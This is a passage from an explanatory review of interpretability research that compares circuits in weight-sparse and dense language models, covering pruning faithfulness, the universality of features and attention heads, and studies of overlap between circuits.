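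The pruning data gave no reason to prefer the right rule, and adding same-gender prompts would probably solve the problem here. But researchers have to think of the competing rule before they can write prompts that rule it out, and for an unfamiliar behaviour they may not know the competing rules. Causal scrubbing has a related weakness. Redwood Research note that it can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. On opposite-gender prompts, a detector of the second name's gender could pass as a detector of the first name's, unless the hypothesis also specified which words the node depends on.

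### How normalisation helps a weak circuit

Drori also found one way a small circuit can perform better than it should. Before a transformer computes its output, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by its overall size. Pruning removes many contributions to the stream, so the divisor shrinks and the remaining signal becomes larger than it would otherwise be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that many nodes in the intact model together contribute 6 towards the correct answer, in a stream of size 12. After normalisation, their contribution is 0.5. If a circuit keeps only a sixth of the original contribution, or 1, but the stream's size also falls to 2, the normalised contribution is again 0.5. The circuit then appears to explain the whole answer, although it contains only a sixth of what produces it.

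Drori tested this by recording the divisors in the intact model and using them in the pruned one. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be 1/12, or about 0.08. With the divisors frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Drori considers this the right way to prune, but it did not reliably produce better circuits. On same-gender prompts, it improved the circuits from the 3,072-channel model but worsened those from the 1,024-channel model.

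Gao and colleagues' models also normalise the residual stream. Rescaling the output scores during pruning could give a weak circuit a similar advantage.

### Is the pruning at fault, or the sparse model?

Drori concludes that the results expose a flaw in the pruning method and have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. This seems right, since in all four cases the pruned model differs from the intact one, which may be quite orderly. Drori also thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have needed about 100 nodes even to match a pronoun to a name. The replication doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' circuits, which come from larger models and a different ablation, but a small circuit with a low loss can no longer be presumed faithful.

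A commenter who works on a related method suggests a better test, which is to remove random subsets of the discarded nodes or use an optimiser to search for the subset whose removal does the most damage. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever subset is missing. This test could expose discarded nodes that matter individually but cancel out. Suppose one node adds 3 to the correct answer's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so pruning can discard both and leave them out of the diagram. Removing only the first lowers the score by 3, which shows that the diagram is incomplete. The test would also make it unnecessary to freeze the divisors.

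In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) build this requirement into a method for dividing a dense model's weight matrices into simple parts. For each input, they try to identify the parts the model needs, so that any combination of the others can be weakened or removed without changing its predictions. They measure any change with the KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination and 25 after 160 steps, so the division is far from robust even though they trained it to withstand such searches.

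A faithful circuit may not need to be perfectly robust, however. The commenter points out that a search free to choose a different subset for every input could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter recommends making the search choose one subset for a whole batch of text. Deciding how much damage a faithful circuit should withstand still requires judgement.

Drori tried a simpler measure of faithfulness, which ranks nodes by how much the task loss rises when each is removed and counts how many of the top 20 appear in the circuit. Every circuit Drori examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on almost every input and had no obvious meaning, so they may only keep the network's activations in their usual range, in which case a circuit diagram could reasonably leave them out.

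A better pruning method might also change the comparison of circuit sizes, and Drori wants someone to check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits when the pruning method is faithful. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) gives some reason to expect a change. It compared a dense image-recognition model with versions that had most of their weights deleted after training. When it used activations from other images in place of the averages, the version with 70% of its weights at zero still had larger circuits than the dense model, but the version with 90% at zero no longer differed clearly from the dense model.

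### Evidence from single weights

In their study of individual weights, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid these problems by changing one weight at a time in an otherwise intact model and never extracting a circuit. They don't search over combinations of nodes, so they can't assemble a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method, a language model proposes about 100 rules for when a weight matters, and the best-scoring rule might fit accidents of the text. Even a rule that picks out a random half of all tokens will recover about half of the weight's effect and score about 0.5, against a pass mark of 0.75. They therefore divided their text into 12 slices, chose each rule on the first, scored it on the second, and then scored it on the other ten. A weight counts as robustly interpretable only if its rule's average score over those ten slices meets the pass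 mark and is reliably better than an uninformative rule's score.

| Model | Same text | One new slice | Ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that pass. Stricter checking lowers every figure, but it lowers the dense models' figures proportionally more. It also explains a discrepancy between versions of the study. An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which are the results from one new slice. (The abstract of the later version gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns.)

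The gap between sparse and dense models is more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but never changed the order of the four models. The rates may also be too low, because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens and can't express something like "this phrase refers to a person".

Such a rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. These results therefore support the view that sparse models have more readable parts, but they don't confirm any particular circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found that a neuron in one of Drori's sparse models is more complicated than its natural label suggests, like the digit neuron described earlier. It is active on verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered", but only six of its 20 most influential input weights respond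 to such verbs. Three others suppress the neuron on verbs of thought, such as "believed", and seven respond to punctuation.

### What a circuit must show before a comparison with dense models

If a circuit misdescribes the sparse model it was extracted from, finding the same circuit in a dense model could mean only that the pruning method produced the same error in both. Failing to find it would be equally uninformative. The claim that a circuit describes its sparse model therefore needs direct evidence, and a good score on the task is not enough.

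*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets out three criteria: the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and the circuit has no unnecessary parts. Drori's findings suggest a fourth, that each node must do the same job in the intact model as in the pruned one. Comparing a node's activations before and after pruning is an easy way to check this, and would have exposed the false question detector immediately.

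Matching the model's average accuracy is also not enough to show that a circuit preserves its behaviour. Suppose the model and the circuit each answer 90 of 100 prompts correctly, but make their ten mistakes on different prompts. They have the same accuracy but disagree on 20 prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that averages can hide such failures and notes that many published circuits don't pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

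Different circuits can also pass the same test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit faithful on a set of prompts if it performs almost as well as the full model, and calls a model's circuits non-unique if two different ones are faithful on the same prompts. For example, circuits for either of Drori's two pronoun rules can score well on opposite-gender prompts. Researchers can look for such alternatives by repeating the pruning from different starting points and testing the resulting circuits on prompts unlike those used for pruning.

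A higher faithfulness score does not reliably identify the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four circuit-finding methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks, producing 1,680 circuits, and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. Sometimes the circuit with the better faithfulness score behaved worse on new prompts, and changing the ablation could change which circuit looked better.

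By these standards, the string-closing and bracket-counting circuits are the strongest candidates for comparison with dense models. Gao and colleagues checked parts of the string circuit on ordinary code in the intact model, and the bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes that they had not used to find it. The variable-type circuit has less support because they inferred its algorithm mainly by inspection. They did not work out the mechanisms for the other 17 tasks by hand, so those circuits are evidence of how compactly a sparse model can do a task under ablation, but not yet of which algorithm it uses.

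## Do ordinary dense networks learn the same circuits as one another?

Comparisons among dense models show fairly good agreement on the steps of a computation, but much less on which neurons and heads carry out those steps. These comparisons are the baseline for comparing a sparse model with a dense one. For example, a sparse model and a dense model might close strings with different neurons, but that would mean little if two dense models, trained on the same text from different random starting weights, differed just as much.

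### The universality hypothesis

In *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, Chris Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models. The third claim is the universality hypothesis. Their evidence for it included curve-detecting units, which they found in the early layers of many image models, along with similar circuits for computing them.

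If dense networks learn the same circuits as one another, researchers could use a catalogue of motifs like the one OpenAI hopes for on every new model. Otherwise, they would have to analyse every important model from scratch, though they might still learn general principles from small ones.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) divide the hypothesis into four kinds of universality, which correspond closely to the four kinds of sameness set out earlier (behaviour, algorithm, features and components). They add that any test also has to specify what differs between the models, such as the random seed (which fixes the starting weights), the size, the data or the training method. Two models that agree despite different seeds might not agree after a larger change.

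### Algorithms

The clearest early test used tasks from group theory. A finite group is a set of elements that combine in pairs, such as the hours on a clock under addition or the 120 ways to reorder five objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to predict the combination of two elements.

By their account, the networks turn each element into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and choose the answer whose matrix best fits the product. On a clock, the matrices are rotations. If θ(x) is the angle for hour x, a candidate answer c gets the score

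2 cos(θ(a) + θ(b) − θ(c))

which is highest when c is correct. Take 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock. A network that rotates by 30° per hour adds 270° and 150° to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, the angle for 2 o'clock. A network that rotates by 150° per hour adds 270° and 30° to get 300°, which in that network is the angle for 2 o'clock. Both networks get the right answer by adding rotations, but they represent the hours by different angles.

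Chughtai and colleagues found this pattern in their trained networks. Across seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds for each combination, they concluded that every network followed the algorithm. But in 50 networks trained to combine reorderings of five objects, both the number of matrix types and the types themselves varied between seeds, and the networks did not reliably learn the simplest types. Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence for the weak form of universality described earlier and against the strong form. Even a shared algorithm isn't guaranteed on such tasks, since later studies found more than one algorithm for modular addition, the clock task.

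A year later, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result in language models. The study traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using copies saved throughout 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", which researchers call indirect object identification.

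Pythia's method has three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this information to steer attention away from "John". A final set copies the remaining name to the output, with help from heads that lower the score of the repeated name. To check whether a model still used a given step, Tigges and colleagues disabled that step's connections and measured the damage as a share of the damage from disabling everything that could feed into the same place. Once the circuit had formed, this share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step.

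Individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but the algorithm did not change correspondingly. Another head, which predicted the next item in a sequence ("Friday" after "Thursday"), lost that function late in training, just as a head in a later layer gained it.

The larger Pythia models used mostly the same types of attention head, although the 160-million-parameter circuit lacked one type that the others had. Tigges and colleagues also found that the heads that suppress repeated words help in Pythia by lowering the score of the wrong name, whereas in GPT-2's circuit for this task they lower the score of the correct one. They caution that they studied simple tasks and a single model family, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

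Work in 2026 has compared model families more directly, with mixed results. *Test, then Route* (2026) examines how models follow an if-then rule given in the prompt. Two Gemma models and a Qwen model all test the condition in their middle layers and then select the answer, but the gap between these stages varies. In the smaller Gemma model, the stages are within two layers of each other, while in the Qwen model the test peaks at layer 23 and the answer starts to emerge at layer 30.

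*Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that tasks that share machinery in GPT-2 Small mostly also share it in Pythia-160M, a model from a different family. One exception is a task linking people to professions, which shares machinery with a gendered-pronoun task in GPT-2 but is separate in Pythia.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) found much less agreement. Xu took four tasks and three models with about a billion active parameters or fewer, sorted attention heads into types by what they attend to, and disabled each type in turn. No two of the 12 task-model combinations shared the same most important head type and showed a similar effect from disabling it. This standard is demanding, because the combinations include different tasks and because two models can follow the same steps while relying on them to different degrees. The models also differed in training data or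 architecture, and one was a mixture-of-experts model. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that Pythia's consistency extends to other model families.

### Features

Researchers often compare features using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. But two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model can learn different dictionaries. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that autoencoders differing only in their random seed shared only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features when each feature had to be matched to exactly one counterpart.

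Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found far more agreement. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring if another autoencoder had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Many features recurred in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. One-to-one matching gave nearly the same result, so a stricter matching rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two studies. The studies also used different models and different autoencoders.

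The features that failed to recur mattered less to the model's predictions, because removing four times as many of them did less damage than removing stable ones. They often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise, but each autoencoder divided the region up differently. Similarly, two surveyors can both describe every point in a field exactly, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

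A mismatch between two models' features may therefore come from the autoencoders. This affects any comparison that relies on them, including the one in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A useful control is to train two autoencoders on each model and measure how well each pair agrees before comparing the models.

Measures that compare whole layers avoid this problem and tend to show more agreement. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that used a linear map to join the first part of one network to the last part of another, with little loss of performance. This suggests that the two networks carry similar information at that point, even if their individual units don't correspond.

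### Neurons and heads

Agreement is weakest for individual components. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons in different models that were active on the same text. Some neurons will match fairly well by chance, so they took each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted its highest correlation with random mixtures of that model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged across the other models, was above 0.5.

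In the medium-sized GPT-2, about 1.3% of neurons (1,253 of 98,304) passed the cut-off. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary, but the conditions were favourable because the models compared had the same architecture and training data. The neurons that passed were unusually easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, some to a comma just before the current token, and some to medical text. A catalogue of shared neurons might therefore be useful, even though it would leave out nearly all of each model's neurons.

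Attention heads match better, but how well they match varies by layer. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for most and five for the largest. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy, comparing attention patterns over 100 prompts, where a score of 1 means identical attention. In an eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in one of the earliest layers and about 0.70 in a middle layer. Since attention weights are never negative, even unrelated heads usually score above zero, so 0.70 is weaker agreement than it may seem.

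Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly, so the mismatch was not mainly due to similar heads sitting in different layers. Scores fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 tokens to 50. In the deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's output, so studying only the stable heads could miss important ones. The residual stream was considerably more stable than the heads, consistent with the whole-layer results.

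### Several circuits in one model

The differences between models are harder to interpret because a single model can yield several circuits for the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that computed it perfectly on their own. On average, each could be validly read as a set of logic gates in more than 500 ways. For example, exclusive or can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

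Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of valid explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced that number. A language model is much wider and trained on far more tasks, so these results don't show how ambiguous its circuits should be. Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a model. Multiple explanations are more of a problem for comparing models, because whether two models appear to share a circuit may depend on which circuit the researcher happened to extract from each.

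Larger models have the same problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 for circuits that did the John-and-Mary task, penalizing the reuse of connections from a circuit they had already found. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Without the penalty, 20 runs that differed only in their random start found circuits that averaged 987 connections and had just 20 in common.

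The two circuits are less independent than this suggests. Removing the smaller one from the model leaves about 93% of the larger one in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, which is about chance. So the larger circuit cannot take over in the otherwise intact model. One likely reason is that the few connections the circuits share matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues intersected many circuits and found a core of 11 connections that was over 90% accurate by itself, and a core of three that was 87% accurate. But when they searched separately for each order in which the two names can appear, they found circuits that did not need even the core of three.

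The number of alternatives also depends on how strict the test is, and some of the apparent variety comes from lenient tests. With another pruning method, circuits overlapped by as little as 6% when the test only required them to choose the right name. When they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%.

Circuits with different connections can also perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D and must continue a later A B C with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million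 parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

The team also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy the answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the two circuits in six models that used separate components for copying and recall. The team did not look for differences at particular token positions or among the features inside a component, so the copying circuits could still differ there.

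Sometimes, though, a model does use different mechanisms for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which a Qwen model had to track which attribute belonged to which entity. A circuit found with one version of the prompt scored 39% for faithfulness on a second version, while the circuit found with that second version scored 93% on it. In both studies, running a circuit on the prompts used to find the other circuit was more informative than counting the connections the two shared. This test can't be applied directly to two separately trained models, because a list of heads from one cannot be run in the other.

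Overlap also depends on what counts as a part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted a circuit for every prompt in six tasks and five models. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, a median of 89% of the parts in a prompt's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's prompts, compared with 4% when the parts were single neurons.

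Circuits for different tasks used largely the same MLP blocks, so high overlap in heads and blocks was little evidence about a task. Disabling another task's circuit did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own. The circuits depended even more on the method used to find them than on the task. Two methods applied to the same task and model produced circuits with an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while circuits for two different tasks found by one method averaged 0.56. Two research groups using different methods on different models could easily mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the models.

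### Agreement under a new constraint

Nearly all of these comparisons vary the seed, size, amount of training or model family, but the networks still share an ordinary dense design and similar training methods. They may arrive at similar algorithms because few methods work well for the task, or because this kind of training favours one of several good methods. A weight-sparse model should learn the same algorithm in the first case but might not in the second, because the sparsity constraint changes what training favours. Repeating the training with new seeds can't distinguish between these explanations, since both predict that the dense networks will agree.

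Gurnee and colleagues varied the seed because they assumed this was the smallest possible change, and hoped it would roughly bound how similar models would be after larger changes. Forcing 999 in 1,000 weights to zero is a much larger change.

Even a mild pressure on the weights can affect how far networks agree. When Bali and colleagues retrained their models with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, attention heads matched substantially better between seeds. They note that such choices may have no appreciable effect on a model's performance. Sparse training might likewise make sparse models agree more with one another. That would make their circuits easier to catalogue, but it would not make sparse models more like dense ones, which train without the pressure toward sparsity.

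Pressure to use fewer connections can also move a behaviour into different connections after training. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removed a dense model's least important connections for a task and trained a small add-on to restore the original outputs through those that remained. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, the resulting circuit was smaller than the best one found by standard searches of the unchanged model, about eight times smaller on average. The same procedure without the extra training usually left a larger circuit, so the training had changed how the model did the task. For the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, 17 of the 24 remaining heads had known roles in the original mechanism. But this procedure starts from a dense model's existing solution and only has to compress it, whereas Gao and colleagues' models learn under a tightening limit on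 their weights from early in training.

A fair comparison of sparse and dense models needs a second dense model, trained on the same data with a different seed and analysed with the same tools. If the two dense models share only 2% of their neurons, a 2% overlap between a sparse model and either of them can't be attributed to sparsity. If dense models reliably perform the steps of a task in one order and the sparse model uses another, that would be much stronger evidence that the sparsity constraint had changed the computation.

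## What matches when sparse and dense models are compared directly?

Sparse and dense models behave very similarly, but their components match poorly. Neither result establishes whether they share an algorithm. Gao and colleagues compared the predictions and mistakes of their sparse models with those of dense ones. Two other teams compared attention heads and connections. One made its sparse model from a dense one, and the other trained the two kinds of model separately.

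### Which tokens the models find hard

Gao and colleagues compared the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens and found a strong correlation, about as strong as the one between dense models trained with different seeds. The same tokens therefore tend to be easy or hard to predict for both kinds of model. In a Python file, for example, `range` is a likely continuation after `for i in`, whereas the name of a new variable could be almost anything. Gao and colleagues offer the correlation as preliminary evidence that sparse and dense models may have similar circuits.

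The comparison between seeds makes the result more useful. If sparse models relied on unusual shortcuts, they would probably have high losses on different tokens than dense models do, and the correlation between sparse and dense losses would be weaker than the correlation between two dense models. But the losses of almost any two competent models will be highly correlated, because much of the variation comes from the text. For example, if one model has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 5.0 on four tokens and another has losses of 0.2, 0.1, 3.2 and 4.8, the correlation is above 0.99, even though the first token is easier for one model and the second is easier for the other.

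A stricter test would subtract each token's average loss across many models from each model's loss on that token, then compare the differences. These would show where a model does unusually well or badly, which is more likely to depend on its method.

### The failure on long lists

Shared mistakes can be better evidence than shared successes that two models use the same method, since different methods may agree on ordinary inputs but fail on different unusual ones. Gao and colleagues had a specific mistake to look for because the bracket-counting circuit averages an opening-bracket signal over the text so far to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two.

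Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the model writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.10 and one otherwise. A nested list with three opening brackets in its first 20 tokens has an average of 0.15, so the model closes it correctly. If the last inner list continues until the text is 40 tokens long, the average falls to 0.075 and the model wrongly writes one bracket. At 60 tokens the average is 0.05, the same as for a 20-token flat list with one opening bracket. Gao and colleagues call this context dilution.

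The sparse model does fail in this way, and the same attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the failure is not peculiar to weight-sparse models. This is a success for their approach, because they found a weakness in dense models by studying a circuit in a sparse one. OpenAI has this kind of use in mind for a catalogue of motifs. But the result doesn't show that the dense models also average their brackets, because other methods could fail on long lists too.

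For example, a dense model might look for the outer bracket directly. A softmax splits attention across all tokens. Suppose the bracket has a weight of 20 and every other token has a weight of 1 before the softmax divides by the total. The bracket gets 20/39 of the attention (51%) among 20 tokens, but 20/219 (9%) among 200. Its signal fades as the text grows, even though the model is looking up one bracket and not estimating how common brackets are.

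A model that relies mostly on recent tokens would also fail, because a long inner list separates the outer bracket from the end of the text. Both kinds of model may also learn to predict a single bracket after a long run of numbers if long nested lists are rare in the training code.

Adding stray opening brackets to the text could help distinguish some of these explanations. If a dense model averages, the extra brackets should correct its mistake. In the 40-token example, two stray brackets in an earlier comment would raise the average to 5/42, or about 0.12, and the model would write two closing brackets again. If the model relies on recent tokens, stray brackets far back in the text shouldn't help.

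Researchers could also look inside the dense model. Gao and colleagues linked the sparse model's mistakes to the strength of its list-depth channel. The equivalent evidence for a dense model would be a signal that weakens in proportion to the length of the text, and a demonstration that strengthening the signal restores the second bracket.

### Making a dense model's attention sparse

Components are easier to compare when the two models have a common origin, so that a given head in one corresponds to a particular head in the other. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took trained dense models and continued training them until their attention was sparse. The weights stay dense, but the *attention edges* become sparse. An edge here means that one token reads from another through a particular head, whereas an edge in Gao and colleagues'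 circuits is an individual weight.

In an ordinary attention head, the softmax never gives a token exactly zero attention, so every token reads at least slightly from every earlier one. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each edge. If q is the query at the reading token and k is the key at the other token, the gate opens with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−q·k))

The gate opens about 98% of the time when q·k is 4 and about 2% of the time when q·k is −4. An open gate leaves the attention unchanged, and a closed gate sets it to zero. The gates use the queries and keys that the head already computes, so they need no new weights, and training can therefore start directly from the dense model.

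The training then closes as many gates as it can while keeping the prediction loss at or below a limit, τ. It does this through the quantity

expected number of open gates + λ × (prediction loss − τ)

The optimiser adjusts the model's weights to reduce this quantity, while the procedure adjusts λ. When the loss is above the limit, λ grows, which makes accurate prediction more important, and when it is below, λ shrinks, which lets the optimiser close more gates. Draye and colleagues also found it helpful to add a term that keeps the sparse model's predictions close to the original model's.

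They applied the method to GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo-7B (7 billion). They allowed GPT-2's loss to rise from 3.48 to a limit of 3.50, and OLMo's from 2.25 to a limit of 2.29. Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits, with 0.22% of attention edges open in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo. In a text of 64 tokens, where each token can attend to itself and to earlier tokens, a head has 2,080 possible edges, so 0.22% is about five edges.

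The circuits also shrank. In one task, the model had to continue a string of letters it had already seen. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to account for 90% of its preference for the right letter, and the sparse version needed 9. For each model, Draye and colleagues tried both zero and mean ablation and reported whichever gave the smaller circuits, so the two counts may come from different ablation methods.

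#### Two ways to add

Draye and colleagues illustrate the effect of sparse attention with two small transformers that add two-digit numbers. Each has four layers with one head per layer. In the sparse model, the attention pattern resembles column addition. For 47 + 38, the units digit of the answer attends to the 7 and the 8 in the first layer, and the tens digit attends to the 4 and the 3. In the second layer, the model reads the carried 1, a step it omits when there is nothing to carry.

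The ordinary transformer also gets the right answer, but its attention is spread over many tokens with no obvious pattern. It might still add by columns, with each step scattered over many edges, or it might use a different method, such as estimating the size of the sum and working out the last digit separately. The attention patterns alone don't show which method it uses. Unlike the sparse GPT-2, the sparse adder did not start from the dense model's weights, so the two may have learned different methods.

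#### How many heads and edges stayed the same

Draye and colleagues measured how much of dense GPT-2's circuit remained in the sparse model. They used the John-and-Mary task and a second task in which the model completes a range of years. After "lasted from the year 1363 to 13", for example, the next two digits should be above 63. They ranked the attention heads in each model by how much replacing a head's activations changed the answer. About 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in both models.

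Agreement was much lower within heads. The open edges in each head of the sparse model were compared with the same number of strongest edges in the corresponding head of the dense model. About 5–10% of the edges matched, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random. A head can therefore remain important to a task while reading from mostly different tokens.

The 40–50% figure is hard to judge because Draye and colleagues don't report the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how many heads are on each list. This version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random lists of 14 heads would share about 10% of their members, while two random lists of 61 would share about 42%.

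The edge figures do have a baseline, but they may exaggerate the difference between the models. Heads in the dense GPT-2 put much of their attention on the first token, especially after the early layers. That token seems to serve much the same purpose as the attention sinks in some of Gao and colleagues' models. The sparse model hardly attends to the first token in its later layers, perhaps because it can close its gates instead. Some of the strongest edges in the dense heads may therefore have no counterpart in the sparse model because they contributed nothing useful.

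A more detailed example suggests that sparse and dense models may share some steps even when they use different numbers of heads. Draye and colleagues traced how features for "large" lead the model to complete "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Five heads carry 80% of this influence in the sparse model, compared with more than 40 heads in the dense model. What the five heads respond to matches other researchers' earlier analysis of this kind of prompt. But this is a single prompt, and the dense circuit was too complicated to compare step by step.

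Draye and colleagues do not consider the low overlap a failure, because they want a model whose computation is simple and expect a preference for sparsity to reorganise that computation. They state that the sparse model is more than the dense circuit with its unimportant edges removed. Their position is reasonable if the sparse model is going to replace the dense one, but the low overlap is a serious limitation if the aim is to explain the dense model, particularly as the conditions favoured a close match. The sparse GPT-2 began with the dense model's weights and learned to imitate its predictions, whereas Gao and colleagues' main sparse models had neither advantage.

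Some of the reorganisation may come from extra training rather than sparsity, because the sparse GPT-2 trained for another 1.2 million steps. *Sparse but Not Simpler*, the study of pruned image-recognition models, controlled for this with a dense model that received the same extra training but kept all its weights. The extra training alone changed several measures of individual neurons and features about as much as pruning did. It also increased the circuits' share of all nodes by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning added another 0.58 points. A similar control for GPT-2 would show how much the overlap in heads and edges falls with longer training alone.

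### Sparse and dense models trained separately

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, the study of Lean proofs by Yang Sheng and Jie Fu mentioned earlier, is closer to Gao and colleagues' setting. It trains sparse models with a limit on how many weights can be nonzero, and separately trains dense models with the same architecture and data.

Each model reads a list of known facts and a goal, then predicts the next command in the proof. If the facts include proofs of p and of q, and the goal is "p and q", the right command joins the two proofs. Other goals, such as "(p and q) or r", require a combination of steps. The main comparison is between a dense model and one in which 75% of the weights are zero. After supervised training and reinforcement learning, both kinds of model correctly answered an average of about 94–97% of the test problems across three seeds.

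The dense and 75%-sparse models also share a weakness. When Sheng and Fu changed the format of the problems or asked for deeper combinations of steps, the models' average accuracy fell from about 96% to below 3%. The simplest explanation is that both had trained on a narrow range of problems. Two models can fail together because of their data, whether or not their circuits are similar, which is a reason for caution about the long-list attack.

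#### Overlap between groups of connections

Sheng and Fu measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of items on at least one of them. If two lists of ten share three items, they contain 17 different items, so the index is 3/17, or about 0.18. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

They first group a circuit's connections by layer, by the types of component connected, and by whether those components also belong to the circuits for simpler proofs. They then compare the ten strongest groups in each model. The dense and 75%-sparse models had an average overlap of 0.163, or slightly fewer than three shared groups out of ten, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline.

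This baseline is demanding because it picks groups at random but favours those that are strong in each model. If the same groups are strong in both models, the random lists will also tend to agree, so the baseline already includes some of the resemblance the test is meant to detect. When Sheng and Fu made every group equally likely, the baseline fell to 0.126, and chance alone would produce an overlap of at least 0.163 only about 4% of the time. The results therefore suggest a weak resemblance and do not show that the circuits are unrelated.

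The study also compares dense models trained with different seeds. The table gives the overlap on problems that the models solved.

| Models compared | Overlap | Baseline favouring strong groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dense and 25% sparse | 0.287 | 0.215 |
| Dense and 50% sparse | 0.326 | 0.186 |
| Dense and 75% sparse | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| Dense and 90% sparse | 0.167 | 0.109 |
| Two dense models | 0.363 | not given |
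| Two 75%-sparse models | 0.549 | not given |

With half its weights at zero, the sparse model resembles the dense one nearly as much as two dense models resemble each other. With 75% or 90% at zero, the overlap is less than half that between two dense models. This is the clearest sign so far that heavy sparsity changes a circuit's structure more than a new seed does. But the evidence is thin, because each comparison between a dense and a sparse model involves a single pair, and the overlap does not fall steadily as sparsity rises. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models are also far sparser than any of these.

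The 75%-sparse models also agreed with one another more than the dense models did. This fits the earlier result that weight decay makes attention heads more consistent between seeds. In both cases, constraining the weights seems to make networks more alike, but here it did not make them more like dense networks. The effect was much smaller for the 90%-sparse models, whose overlap with one another was 0.381.

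#### How ties inflated the overlap between heads

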